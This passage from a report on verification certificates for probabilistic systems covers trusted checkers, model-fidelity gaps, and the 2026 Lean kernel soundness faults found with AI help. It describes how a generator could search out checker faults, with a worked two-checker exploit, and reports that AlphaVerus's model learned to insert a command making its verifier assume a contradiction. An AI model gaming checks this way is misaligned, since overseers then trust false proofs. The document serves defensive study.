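With both improvements, proving 99.9999% took an average of 42 to 175 seconds, depending on the task, but all four tasks have only two dimensions. On two tasks with three dimensions, the method proved 99.9999% for one and 99.99% for the other. On a drone model with four dimensions, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs. Many robots have more than four dimensions, so the size of the grid remains the main obstacle.

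### Certificates given by formulas

Formulas can avoid the grid entirely, even when there are infinitely many states. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, illustrate this with a gambler whose fortune rises by 1 with probability 0.51 and falls by 1 with probability 0.49. The game ends at 0. Starting from 10, the probability of eventual ruin is (49/51)¹⁰, or about 0.67. A certificate for a lower bound consists of three parts:

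- A region, here the fortunes from 0 to 49.
- A function V₀ that does not rise on average inside the region and is at least 1 outside it. The probability of ever leaving the region is then at most the initial value of V₀. Here V₀(x) = (1 − (49/51)ˣ) / (1 − (49/51)⁵⁰), which is about 0.38 for x = 10.
- A ranking function V₁(x) = 50 − x. It falls by 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 on average, so the gambler cannot stay between 0 and 50 for ever.

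Together they prove that the probability of ruin is at least 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. Replacing 50 with 100 raises the bound to about 0.66.

The same construction works for any property that does not depend on how a run begins, such as visiting a place infinitely often. Abate and colleagues prove that a suitable region always exists and can bring the bound as close to the true probability as desired. With finitely many states, the bound can be exact. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) also covers long-run properties with any required probability, but its method is incomplete, so some true claims have no certificate.

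*A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2026) extends the range of provable claims. It gives a program that an earlier type of certificate cannot handle, even though the program contains no randomness. The outer loop copies a counter n into m, an inner loop counts m down to 0, and then n increases by 1. The program returns to the outer loop again and again. The value of m can be used to prove that each inner loop ends, but it jumps to a higher number every time the outer loop restarts. A new type of certificate removes the earlier type's restriction on the value at that point. The most powerful certificates in the paper exist for every claim of this kind that holds with probability 1, but they are hard to find automatically. The second most powerful are easier to find, and a prototype searches for them with an existing constraint solver.

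### Formulas from a language model

A language model can also propose the formula. For the halving example, it might suggest V = x⁴ with ε = 0.0008. The checker computes the expected value after one step, x⁴/16 + 0.015x² + 0.0001, and then has to show that V falls by at least 0.0008 whenever |x| ≥ 0.2. The language model can make this easier by adding the identity

15x⁴/16 − 0.015x² − 0.0009 = (x² − 0.04) · (15x²/16 + 0.0225).

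The left side is the average fall in V minus 0.0008. Both factors on the right are non-negative when |x| ≥ 0.2. To confirm the identity, the checker only needs to multiply out the right side and compare the coefficients as fractions. A small program can do this without floating-point numbers, and it would reject the identity if a coefficient were wrong.

Abate and colleagues use the same idea on a larger scale, without a language model. They search for polynomial certificates using theorems that express the fact that a polynomial is positive on a region through such identities. A solver for real arithmetic then looks for the coefficients.

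The share of proposals that a checker accepts measures how useful the language model is as a generator. It is not evidence that the checker is sound, since a checker that accepted everything would score 100%. The user also has to fix the initial, target and unsafe regions beforehand, because otherwise the language model could propose a valid certificate for an easier claim.

### Which program gives the verdict

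In the work on neural certificates, the verifier in the training loop accepts or rejects each certificate. The theorems of Lechner, Žikelić, Badings and their colleagues show that a network which passes the mathematical test is a valid certificate, but they do not cover the code that performs the test. By contrast, the checker for finite MDPs in the previous section has a machine-checked proof and computes with fractions. The arithmetic solver accepts or rejects the polynomial certificates of Abate and colleagues, although a separate program could check the resulting identities.

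The neural verifiers of 2022 and 2024 use JAX, a numerical library that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers by default. An ordinary certificate for 99.9999% must reach a value near one million, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.06 apart. Logarithmic certificates are less affected, since the learned ones only take values between −20 and 75. But the test accepts any margin above zero, so a rounding error can still turn a narrow failure into a pass. Badings and colleagues do not discuss rounding.

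The published descriptions also contain slips. Lechner and colleagues' printed formula for the expected value multiplies the bound for every noise cell by the same factor, taken from the largest cell. Suppose two cells have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and V is −1 in both. With a factor of 0.9, the formula gives an upper bound of −1.8, which is below the true expected value of −1. This could matter because the method allows candidates with negative values. The two later papers weight each cell by its own probability.

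Žikelić and colleagues' theorem requires the grid test at every grid point next to a state outside the target, even if the point is inside the target. Their pseudocode skips all points inside the target, so a program that follows it literally could miss a violation just outside.

Developers could remove much of this risk without slowing training. A fast floating-point verifier can be used to guide the learner, because a wrong result during training does no harm if a rigorous program repeats the test on the final network. Badings and colleagues report that one round of verification typically takes about 20 seconds, so even a checker a hundred times slower would finish in about half an hour. The rigorous program could also reuse the fast verifier's final grid instead of searching for one that is fine enough.

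## What remains trusted when a certificate is accepted

Certificates let a user accept results from an AI system without trusting the system itself. For a claim about a real vehicle, such as "it collides with probability at most 1/2", the argument needs four premises:

1. If a certificate meets the mathematical conditions, the bound is true of the model.
2. The running program tests exactly those conditions.
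3. The program reads the model and the property that the user meant.
4. The model describes the real system, including the policy that controls it.

If all four premises are true, an accepted bound holds for the real vehicle. None of the premises involves the generator, so a bad generator can only waste time. That is true only if the generator doesn't influence the premises. If it also writes the model, for example, it can make premise 3 or 4 false.

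### Holders and critics of the argument

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that certifies that an AI system meets the specification relative to the model. Dalrymple then directed a programme based on similar ideas at ARIA, a British research funding agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in funding.

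The programme's present director, Nora Ammann, restated the argument in May 2026 in version 2.0 of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She describes AI systems doing the hard search for certificates "while the checker stays small and trusted". She adds that trust then concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. In terms of the four premises, she expects most of the risk to lie in the third and fourth.

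The programme originally aimed to build support for deploying powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building verification tools and dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical processes. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI, but it also makes premise 4 easier to meet, because a verifier can examine a program's actual code, whereas for a power grid someone first has to model the physical world.

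In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) prove that when a program proposes candidates and a correct checker tests them, every "yes" is correct, no matter how the program chose its candidates. But for claims based on data, a checker can only confirm that a value follows from the recorded data, not that the record represents the world correctly. Kang and Kim conclude that a proof of safety moves the remaining risk elsewhere.

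Philipp (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* after building several verified checkers with AI agents: "Zero trust moves trust; it does not remove it." These objections do not refute the first two premises, but they do count against treating an accepted certificate as proof that a system is safe.

### The trusted base of the MDP checker

The checker that Chatterjee and colleagues published in 2025 is a good test of the argument because its mathematics has been verified unusually thoroughly. Premise 1 is the checker's machine-checked soundness theorem, which relies on Isabelle's kernel and on the definitions of an MDP and a reachability probability.

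Premise 2 has weaker support. Isabelle's code generator translates the verified functions into Standard ML, and a compiler turns the result into a program. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) describes a checker built in much the same way and lists what its users must trust, including the kernel, the code generator, the compiler, the hardware and the parser. The table lists what users of the MDP checker must trust.

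| What must be right | Premise | What a fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle's kernel | 1 | Accept a false soundness theorem |
| Definitions in the theorem | 1 | Make it a theorem about some other quantity |
| Code generator | 2 | Change or omit a test |
| Compiler, runtime system and hardware | 2 | Execute a correct program wrongly |
| Big-number arithmetic | 2 | Let a false inequality pass |
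| Code that prints the verdict | 2 | Report a rejection as an acceptance |
| Storm's model construction and export | 3 | Write a wrong transition to the file |
| The checker's model parser | 3 | Load a different model from the one in the file |
| The property and its target states | 3 | Certify the wrong event |
| States, actions and probabilities | 4 | Describe a system that does not exist |

The arithmetic must be trusted because a software library multiplies and compares the checker's exact fractions. An error in the library could make a false test such as 7/12 ≤ 1/2 pass, even though the theorem about fractions is correct.

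The code that reads the certificate needs less trust than the code that reads the model. Suppose the certificate parser misreads 1/2 as 3/5. The checker then tests 3/5, and if the test passes, 3/5 is a true upper bound. The user is misled only if the program reports 1/2, which a checker can avoid by printing the bound it tested. If the model parser misreads the model, however, even the tested bound may be false for the intended system.

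Storm's place in the table is a weakness, because part of this supposedly untrusted generator must still be trusted. Under premise 1, errors in Storm's search for the certificate do no harm. But Storm also builds the MDP from the user's description and exports it to the checker, and Chatterjee and colleagues verified neither step.

### Few lines of code and few assumptions

The number of lines in a checker is a poor measure of how much a user has to assume, although people often call a checker trustworthy because it is small. A program can apply the Bellman operator once and compare two lists in a few dozen lines. Deleting its test of the ranks would make it shorter, but it would then accept false lower bounds. Replacing fractions with doubles would also shorten it, but the user would then have to assume that rounding never changes a verdict.

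Philipp gives line counts for a different kind of checker, which confirms that a logical formula has no solution. The Isabelle specification for one proof format is 26 lines long, and the parser and surrounding program add another 324 unverified lines. The specification is therefore less than a tenth of the code that users must trust directly. Neither count includes the kernel, the code generator or the compiler.

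Philipp's faster version, written in Rust, needs 276 lines of specification and 434 lines of trusted input and output code. This total of 710 lines is about twice the shorter version's 350, but it comes with a verified parser, which the shorter version lacks. The Rust version also depends on different tools, a program verifier for Rust and the Rust compiler, so choosing between the versions means choosing which assumptions to accept.

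A verified compiler can remove another assumption, that the checker was compiled correctly. The guarantee for cake_lpr, which checks the same kind of proof, extends to its machine code. In Philipp's measurements, cake_lpr was about eight times slower than the Rust version, which relies on an unverified compiler.

### Reading the right model and property

A correct checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong problem. Philipp found an example with Sundance, a solver for formulas about numbers and other data. The input temporarily assumed x = 1, withdrew that assumption, and then assumed x = 2. The remaining problem has the solution x = 2, but Sundance ignored the withdrawal and produced a proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. A verified checker accepted the proof because it was correct for the formula that Sundance had passed to the checker.

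Philipp's own checkers for such solvers avoid this by reading the original input themselves. The MDP checker reads the model that Storm exports, so it could not detect an error Storm made in translating the user's description into that model.

Models can change when tools exchange them as files. PRISM's older text format doesn't record the type of model or the numerical precision, so the program that reads the file has to infer them. Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced the UMB format, which stores the model in binary arrays and records both properties in an index, including whether the probabilities are floating-point numbers or fractions. A UMB file can therefore store the braking vehicle's three probabilities as exactly 1/3. It can also label the collision state as a target.

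PRISM, Storm and mcsta all read and write UMB files. mcsta has a strict validator that checks the index and the arrays for consistency before mcsta uses them. Its developers added the validator because a malicious file might otherwise exploit the way mcsta accesses memory. Shared tests send models through the tools and back, and during development they revealed many subtle differences between parsers and exporters. These differences are direct evidence that premise 3 needs testing.

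UMB could also make the checker less dependent on Storm. mcsta could build the model from the same description, and the checker could then test Storm's certificate against mcsta's version. If one tool built the model incorrectly, the checker would probably reject the certificate. The checker would need a parser for UMB, preferably a verified one, and someone would have to match the states, since the tools may number them differently. UMB can store the values of the model's variables in each state, which would make the matching easier.

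The format alone doesn't make premise 3 true. pmc-tools' *The Unified Model Binary Format* calls a UMB file a "compiled" model that doesn't replace descriptions in languages such as PRISM's, so the translation from the readable description remains in the trusted base. UMB also doesn't yet store properties or policies, so the user has to supply the claim separately.

Even a correctly transmitted property may not mean what the user thinks. Suppose the vehicle always brakes, a collision is the only target, and each step in motion earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is infinite under the usual convention, as explained in the first section. It is 3/2 under another convention, which counts the reward a run has collected even if the run never reaches the target. Chatterjee and colleagues cover both conventions, so the user has to know which one a certificate refers to.

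Requirements in English are easier to misread. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, extended a NASA tool called FRET that turns restricted English into logical formulas. They had to decide where a sentence should state its probability. Compare these two requirements:

- If an obstacle appears, the vehicle brakes with probability at least 0.9.
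- With probability at least 0.9, the vehicle brakes if an obstacle appears.

If obstacles appear in 5% of runs and the vehicle never brakes, it violates the first requirement but satisfies the second with probability 0.95, because the other 95% of runs contain no obstacle. A certificate for the second requirement would be valid but dangerously misleading. Mavridou and colleagues chose a sentence structure that can express the first. They test FRET's formulas on random models by comparing PRISM's results with those of a separate program. This can reveal mistranslations, but an engineer still has to choose the right English sentence.

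### A valid certificate for the wrong model

The vehicle example shows what happens when a model contains one wrong number. The three outcomes of braking should each have probability 1/3. Suppose the user types 1/30 for the collision and lets the tool compute the probability of parking as the remainder:

1 − 1/3 − 1/30 = 19/30.

The three probabilities still add up to 1, so a test of their sum finds nothing wrong. The generator now delivers the values 0, 1/20 and 1 for the parked, moving and collided states. For the moving state, the checker computes

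min {19/30 · 0 + 1/3 · 1/20 + 1/30 · 1, 1} = 1/20

and accepts. With suitable ranks, the same values also pass as a lower bound, so the certificates prove that the minimum collision probability is exactly 5%. For the real vehicle it is 50%. The theorem, the program and the arithmetic all worked correctly.

If the user meant to type 1/3, premise 3 is false. If the user typed 1/30 on purpose because of a faulty measurement, premise 4 is false. The checker receives the same file in both cases and gives the same verdict.

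Rounding can have a similar effect. Suppose a state leads to a collision with probability 0.0000004, to a safe stop with probability 0.0000006, and otherwise back to itself. The probability of an eventual collision is 0.4. If an exporter rounds to six decimal places, the first two probabilities become 0 and 0.000001. The probabilities still add up to 1, but the model now has no path to a collision. A certificate that gives the collision probability as 0 passes, even if the checker uses exact fractions.

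A certificate that covers a range of probabilities needs a weaker assumption. Suppose the vehicle always brakes and keeps moving with probability 1/3, while the probability of a collision in one step is uncertain but at most 0.35. The value 0.525 passes the test in the worst case, because

1/3 · 0.525 + 0.35 = 0.525.

The left side is smaller for smaller collision probabilities, so the 52.5% bound holds for the whole range. The user no longer needs the exact probability, but does need good evidence for the limit of 0.35.

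That evidence comes from outside the checker, and it can be much less precise than the certificate. If 1,000 independent tests produce no collision, the data are compatible with a collision probability of 0.3% per test, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. A model that sets this probability to zero could support a certificate for a risk of one in a million, even though the tests cannot establish a risk that low.

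### The same gap in mathematics

Mathematicians face a similar problem when a computer checks a proof. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard discusses what such a check establishes in Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle. One of his examples is a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The formal statement is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

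Lean accepts this as a properly written statement but would reject any attempted proof. A wrong MDP triggers no such rejection, because every finite MDP has true reachability probabilities, and these always have valid certificates. The checker therefore accepts certificates for the mistyped vehicle model just as it does for the correct one.

A formal statement can also be true but weaker than the intended theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers written by AI. Buzzard reports that 290 of the results came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper presents an argument for Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. The main statement in its Lean code is only a corollary, so the code doesn't confirm the conjecture.

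Reading a theorem's statement can be a large task. The recent computer-checked classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that someone managed to prove it. For the reason given above, an accepted MDP certificate provides no comparable evidence that the model is correct.

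### When a neural network is part of the system

If a neural network controls the system, the model has to include the network's actions. One method queries the network for its action in each state and builds the resulting Markov chain. The certificate applies only to that version of the network. If the vehicle's network brakes during the analysis but coasts after an update, the collision probability rises from 1/2 to 1, while the old certificate remains valid for the old chain. Ammann points out that anyone who relies on a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system they are using it for.

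*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies a related idea to networks that produce sequences one element at a time. A program extracts a Markov chain from the network and exports it to PRISM. Every run ends in one of four states: successful, invalid, truncated or low-probability. Only successful outputs can count as meeting the specification, so outputs that the extraction cut off are not counted.

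This is a cautious way to handle an incomplete model, but the extracted probabilities must still match those of the deployed network. Changing a language model's sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, changes these probabilities, so the user would need a new chain and a new certificate.

### When a language model writes the model

A language model can turn an engineer's description into an MDP, but it may also omit an action, reverse a condition or mark the wrong target states. If it also writes the certificate, the certificate can be valid for the MDP while both are wrong about the system. For example, if the language model doesn't mark any state as a collision, the set of targets is empty, the probability of reaching it is 0, and a certificate consisting only of zeros passes.

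Published error rates for MDPs written by language models are hard to find, and the closest measurements concern Lean. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined five collections of formal problems used to test AI provers, containing about 10,000 problems including variants. Automatic tests produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 included a machine-checkable proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions.

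These figures show that faulty formal statements are common enough to matter in material that researchers use to measure progress. They are not an error rate for language models. Some variants contain the same problems, and many findings are only warnings. Automatic tests can't determine whether a statement captures the intended meaning. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected some statements, AI provers' scores rose in some cases and fell in others.

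People can look for similar faults in an MDP before they ask for a certificate. Volk and colleagues recommend simulating and visualising the model first. In the vehicle example, a simulation of the mistyped model would show about one collision in 20 runs instead of one in two, and an engineer who knows the real vehicle would notice the difference. Asking for a positive lower bound on the collision probability would expose the missing target label, because no valid certificate for such a bound exists when the target set is empty.

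Some faults appear only after deployment. Ammann proposes monitoring whether new observations fit the model of the environment. If the model predicts a collision in 1 of 30 braking steps, but 10 of the first 30 steps end in a collision, the operator should stop relying on the certificate, even though the checker would still accept it.

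## Whether checkers hold up when AI systems search for their faults

Accepting a certificate is safe only if the checker tests the conditions in its soundness theorem. A small fault in the checker may do no harm for years if the certificates come from an ordinary solver, but it is much more dangerous if they come from an AI system trained or instructed to get certificates accepted.

### Why search is harder on a checker than random error

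If a checker wrongly accepts one in a million invalid certificates, it will almost certainly reject a single invalid certificate from a buggy solver. But a generator that submits a new one after every rejection has a 63% chance of getting one accepted within a million attempts, and 99% within five million. These figures assume that the generator guesses at random. An AI system that can read the checker's source code may find the fault directly.

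The guarantee that Kang and Kim proved for every "yes" holds only if the checker is correct. Their theorem also shows that a generator that eventually tries every possible certificate will find one that the checker accepts for every claim that has one. If the checker is faulty, these claims can include false ones, and a better generator will find certificates for them sooner.

Some models have already learned to pass a verifier without proving that their programs are correct. Philipp cites AlphaVerus, an AI system that writes verified Rust programs. Without filters, its model learned to insert a command that makes the verifier assume a contradiction, which lets any proof succeed. In a similar system, AutoVerus, filters rejected 12% of the candidate proofs as unsafe. These models used a feature of the verifier, so they didn't need to find a bug in it.

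There is less evidence of AI systems exploiting bugs in proof checkers on their own initiative. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit faults in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. Lean's reference manual nonetheless counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It distinguishes malicious proofs, which are designed to mislead, from honest ones, which may contain mistakes.

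### The Lean kernel faults of 2026

The best-documented test of a small checker against AI systems searching for its faults took place in Lean in the summer of 2026. Users write proofs in a convenient language, and an untrusted front end translates them for Lean's kernel, the small program that checks them. For proofs from doubtful sources, Lean's developers recommend comparator, a tool that rechecks an exported copy of the proof. Users can also run an independent kernel such as nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

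According to Breitner, who works on Lean, this arrangement worked well for many years, and people found very few soundness faults before AI models became good at finding them.

Patrick Hulin found the first fault of the summer with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel did not check one kind of declaration for variables that nothing introduces. A malicious program could use the fault to prove any statement, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks were already possible. The fault did not affect comparator. Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 with a fix on 22 July.

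Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof, although it was invalid.

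de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Lean's users can define data types in terms of other data types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To process such a definition, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. Parameters that play no part in the contents of a type vanished in this step, so the kernel never checked them. Lean's front end does check them, but a program can bypass it and send a definition straight to the kernel.

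nanoda checked these parameters, but the older version had an unrelated fault: it did not compare the type name in expressions that read one field of a record. Kumar's proof combined the two faults. Someone else had reported the fault in nanoda, and a fix had appeared a week before the report about Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

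On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released version 4.32.2 the same day. In the release notes, they warn that the fault also affected comparator and advise anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. His findings led to six more fixes in version 4.33.0, released on 10 August. According to Lean's notes, three of them repaired soundness faults and one repaired a possible soundness fault. One of the confirmed faults affected users of comparator unless they also ran an external checker.

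Selsam used OpenAI's internal models to find three further ways to prove a contradiction, and Lean closed them in version 4.34.0 on 14 September:

- The kernel stored earlier answers about which expressions are equal, then combined them to answer new questions. Its answer could therefore depend on the order of the questions.
- One test returned "no" for a malformed expression instead of rejecting it, so the kernel skipped a restriction that should have applied.
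- A 32-bit counter in Lean's runtime system could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, which corrupted the data the kernel was using.

Version 4.34.0 also requires a newer release of GMP, a library for calculating with large numbers, because bugs in older releases could make Lean's results unsound in rare cases. The MDP checker also relies on a large-number library for its exact fractions.

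A fault can also mislead users without involving the kernel's logic. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed with its usual check marks. The fault was in a function that extracts part of a text. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found it while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6.

### The dispute over independent checking

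Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz disproof on 30 July. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent proof checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Independent checking requires Lean to store complete proofs, which use a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either.

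Paulson would prefer a smaller kernel. In Lean, the rules for complicated data types are part of the kernel, so a mistake in them can make a contradiction provable. Isabelle instead constructs such types outside the kernel from a few basic axioms. A mistake in that construction makes a proof fail but can't produce a false theorem. He admits that building everything this way is hard work.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, replied that independent checking still works, because the Collatz disproof needed two different bugs in two programs. He also reported that nanoda caught all the mistakes Selsam had found by then. The table also includes the faults from September.

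| Fault | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (4.32.2) | Only an outdated version did |
| Selsam's first findings (4.33.0) | No |
| Combined answers about equality (4.34.0) | No |
| Malformed expression not rejected (4.34.0) | Yes |
| Counter overflow (4.34.0) | No, nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime |

This record supports de Moura on the practical question, since anyone who used an up-to-date nanoda in addition to Lean would have rejected most of these false proofs. The record doesn't quite refute Paulson's historical claim, because people and AI models found the faults by studying the kernel, not by noticing that nanoda disagreed with it. Slides from Lean (2026) also describe disagreement between kernels as a way to expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

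The September fault that nanoda shared shows that separately written programs can contain the same mistake, and the Collatz disproof shows that an invalid certificate can pass two checkers even when their mistakes differ. If two checkers each accept one in a million invalid certificates and their faults are unrelated, a random invalid certificate passes both about once in a trillion times. But a generator can search for a certificate that triggers both faults.

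The vehicle example shows how this could happen with MDP certificates. Suppose the generator falsely claims that the minimum collision probability from s is at most 1/20. Its certificate gives s the value 1/20, and one update gives

min {1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 1/20 + 1/3 · 1, 1} = 7/20,

so a correct checker rejects it. Now suppose one checker skips state s because of an indexing fault. Another tests every state but compares fractions wrongly if their numerators are longer than 64 bits. A generator that knows both faults can choose a value very close to 1/20 with a long enough numerator, and both checkers accept. An ordinary solver would be very unlikely to make this mistake by accident.

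De Moura rejects a proposal to restrict which programs can send definitions directly to the kernel. An attacker could write a proof file by hand or change the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself. Similarly, a checker for MDP certificates must not rely on the generator to avoid malformed numbers or missing states.

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, discusses the logic that Lean implements. He refers to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some additional axioms. Hales considers this some reassurance for mathematicians used to set theory. Werner's result is evidence about the logic, but the faults of 2026 were in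 the program that implements it.

Hales values mathematics above all for its reliability. The amount of material to check is growing fast. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has about 500,000 lines and took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines, which AI agents wrote in 11 days. Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hales's post, calls the season a "summer of soundness bugs". It says his main concern is whether people can still understand why a proof works and trust the whole chain of checking.

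### Isabelle's record

The verified MDP tools depend on Isabelle, so its soundness record matters more to them than Lean's. Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness faults in Isabelle and says he can't exclude a serious new one. The number found is small, he says, though larger than for two related proof assistants, HOL Light and HOL4. Although he is not a neutral judge of Isabelle, he recommends those two, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to users who care most about soundness.

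A low number of known faults is weaker evidence that a checker is sound than it was before 2026. Lean's kernel had a good record until people searched it with strong AI models. According to Breitner, the number of reported faults briefly rose in other proof assistants too.

However, the MDP checker exposes Isabelle's kernel to much less pressure than Lean's kernel faces. Chatterjee and colleagues wrote their soundness proof to establish a true theorem and checked it in Isabelle, so a fault in the kernel would matter only if the proof happened to depend on it. An AI system that submits certificates today interacts only with the finished checker. The risk is greater if an AI system also writes the soundness proof, because it can then search for faults in Isabelle's kernel.

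### Kernels with proofs of their own

Lean's developers responded to the faults by adding verified kernels. Breitner had first tried a kernel that justifies each of its steps in a simpler logic based on set theory. This kernel needs no general correctness proof, because it produces evidence for every proof it accepts. It checked a large part of mathlib, Lean's main library, but the extra steps made it too slow for practical use.

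He then turned to con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under his supervision. The consistency theorem states that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A collection containing a proof of 0 = 1 has no such model, so con-leche cannot accept one if the theorem is true and the program runs correctly.

de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking mathlib. With eight threads, it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds. In November, when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

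The consistency proof leaves three assumptions:

- The set theory used for the model must itself be consistent.
- The official Lean kernel must have been right to accept the consistency proof. This is somewhat circular, because faults in that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche.
- Lean's compiler and runtime, including the large-number library, must run con-leche correctly.

A second kernel, con-ron, addresses the last assumption. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He proved with Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, that the translation follows the same algorithm. Rust's compiler and runtime are unlikely to share a bug with Lean's, so a false proof that relies on such a bug is unlikely to pass both kernels. Con-ron offers no protection if the consistency proof itself is wrong, because it uses con-leche's algorithm.

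Lean 4.35.0 includes four kernels besides the official one: con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. The last is written in Lean and closely follows the official kernel. *Lean4Lean* reports correctness proofs for parts of it and running times 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel's. A single command rechecks a project with all five kernels, and also with a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption.

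The size of a proof limits how many people can repeat such checks. Kevin Buzzard writes in his Xena post that his computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. De Moura mentions another project with more than 50 million lines and says the present method of using external kernels does not scale to that size. MDP certificates are far easier to recheck because the verified checker runs quickly.

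### Checkers written by AI agents

Philipp's project from November 2026 goes further, because no person reviewed its checkers' code or proofs. AI agents, most running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote everything. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which define what each checker must guarantee.

The checkers handle certificates from three kinds of solver. SAT solvers determine whether a formula with true-or-false variables has a solution. SMT solvers do the same for formulas that also contain numbers and other data. Answer-set solvers search for solutions to a system of logical rules. For most certificate formats, the agents wrote two checkers:

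1. One group of agents wrote a specification in Isabelle, proved a checker sound and let Isabelle generate the program.
2. Other agents wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs.

The two checkers use separate data structures, proofs and compilers. Only the format for fixed-length binary numbers and floating-point numbers has a single checker. After the review, a software guard prevents the agents that write a checker from changing its specification.

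A weak point in the design was z3, the large SMT solver that Verus relies on, which has had dozens of soundness bugs. Philipp's agents extended z3 to produce certificates for its answers. Verifying 17 example programs and the three Rust checkers required 3,726 queries to z3. Both SMT checkers accepted the certificates for 3,710 of them, and the checker for binary numbers handled the other 16, so no result depends on trusting z3. This took about as long as the verification with Verus.

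The method covers the whole collection, but it may not work as well on other code. Nine of the examples came from an earlier tutorial by Philipp, and an agent wrote the other eight to explore Verus's features before the certificate format existed. Philipp notes that the result shows only that the format covers the code it was designed for.

The table gives the size of the code. The specifications are part of the Isabelle and Rust totals, or closely follow them, so the rows should not be added up.

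| Material | Lines |
|---|---|
| Isabelle definitions and proofs | 44,653 |
| Rust code of the three fast checkers | 87,245 |
| Standard ML written by agents for parsers and control programs | 7,545 |
| Standard ML generated by Isabelle | 21,529 |
| Untrusted Python tools | 18,929 |
| Isabelle specifications for human review | 2,546 |
| Matching specifications for Verus | 2,538 |

A person has to review about 5,000 lines instead of more than 130,000. Unverified parsers, control programs and output code add almost 8,500 lines to what a user must trust. No human read the parsers. Philipp relies on testing and, in most cases, comparison with a second parser.

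### Faults in existing checkers and solvers

Philipp's agents also compared their checkers with existing tools and found soundness faults in three proof checkers and five solvers. One of the proof checkers, drat-trim, misread numbers with a leading zero. In the file format, −010 means that variable 10 is false, but drat-trim read 010 as an octal number, which is 8 in decimal. Given a formula that required variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, it read the formula as requiring variable 8 to be both true and false. It therefore accepted an invalid proof that the formula has no solution.

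Another checker, lrat-check, accepted a final step that claimed a contradiction without giving a reason. The tests produced 229 cases of this fault. A third, lrat-trim, accepted a proof that used an always-true clause as if it established something.

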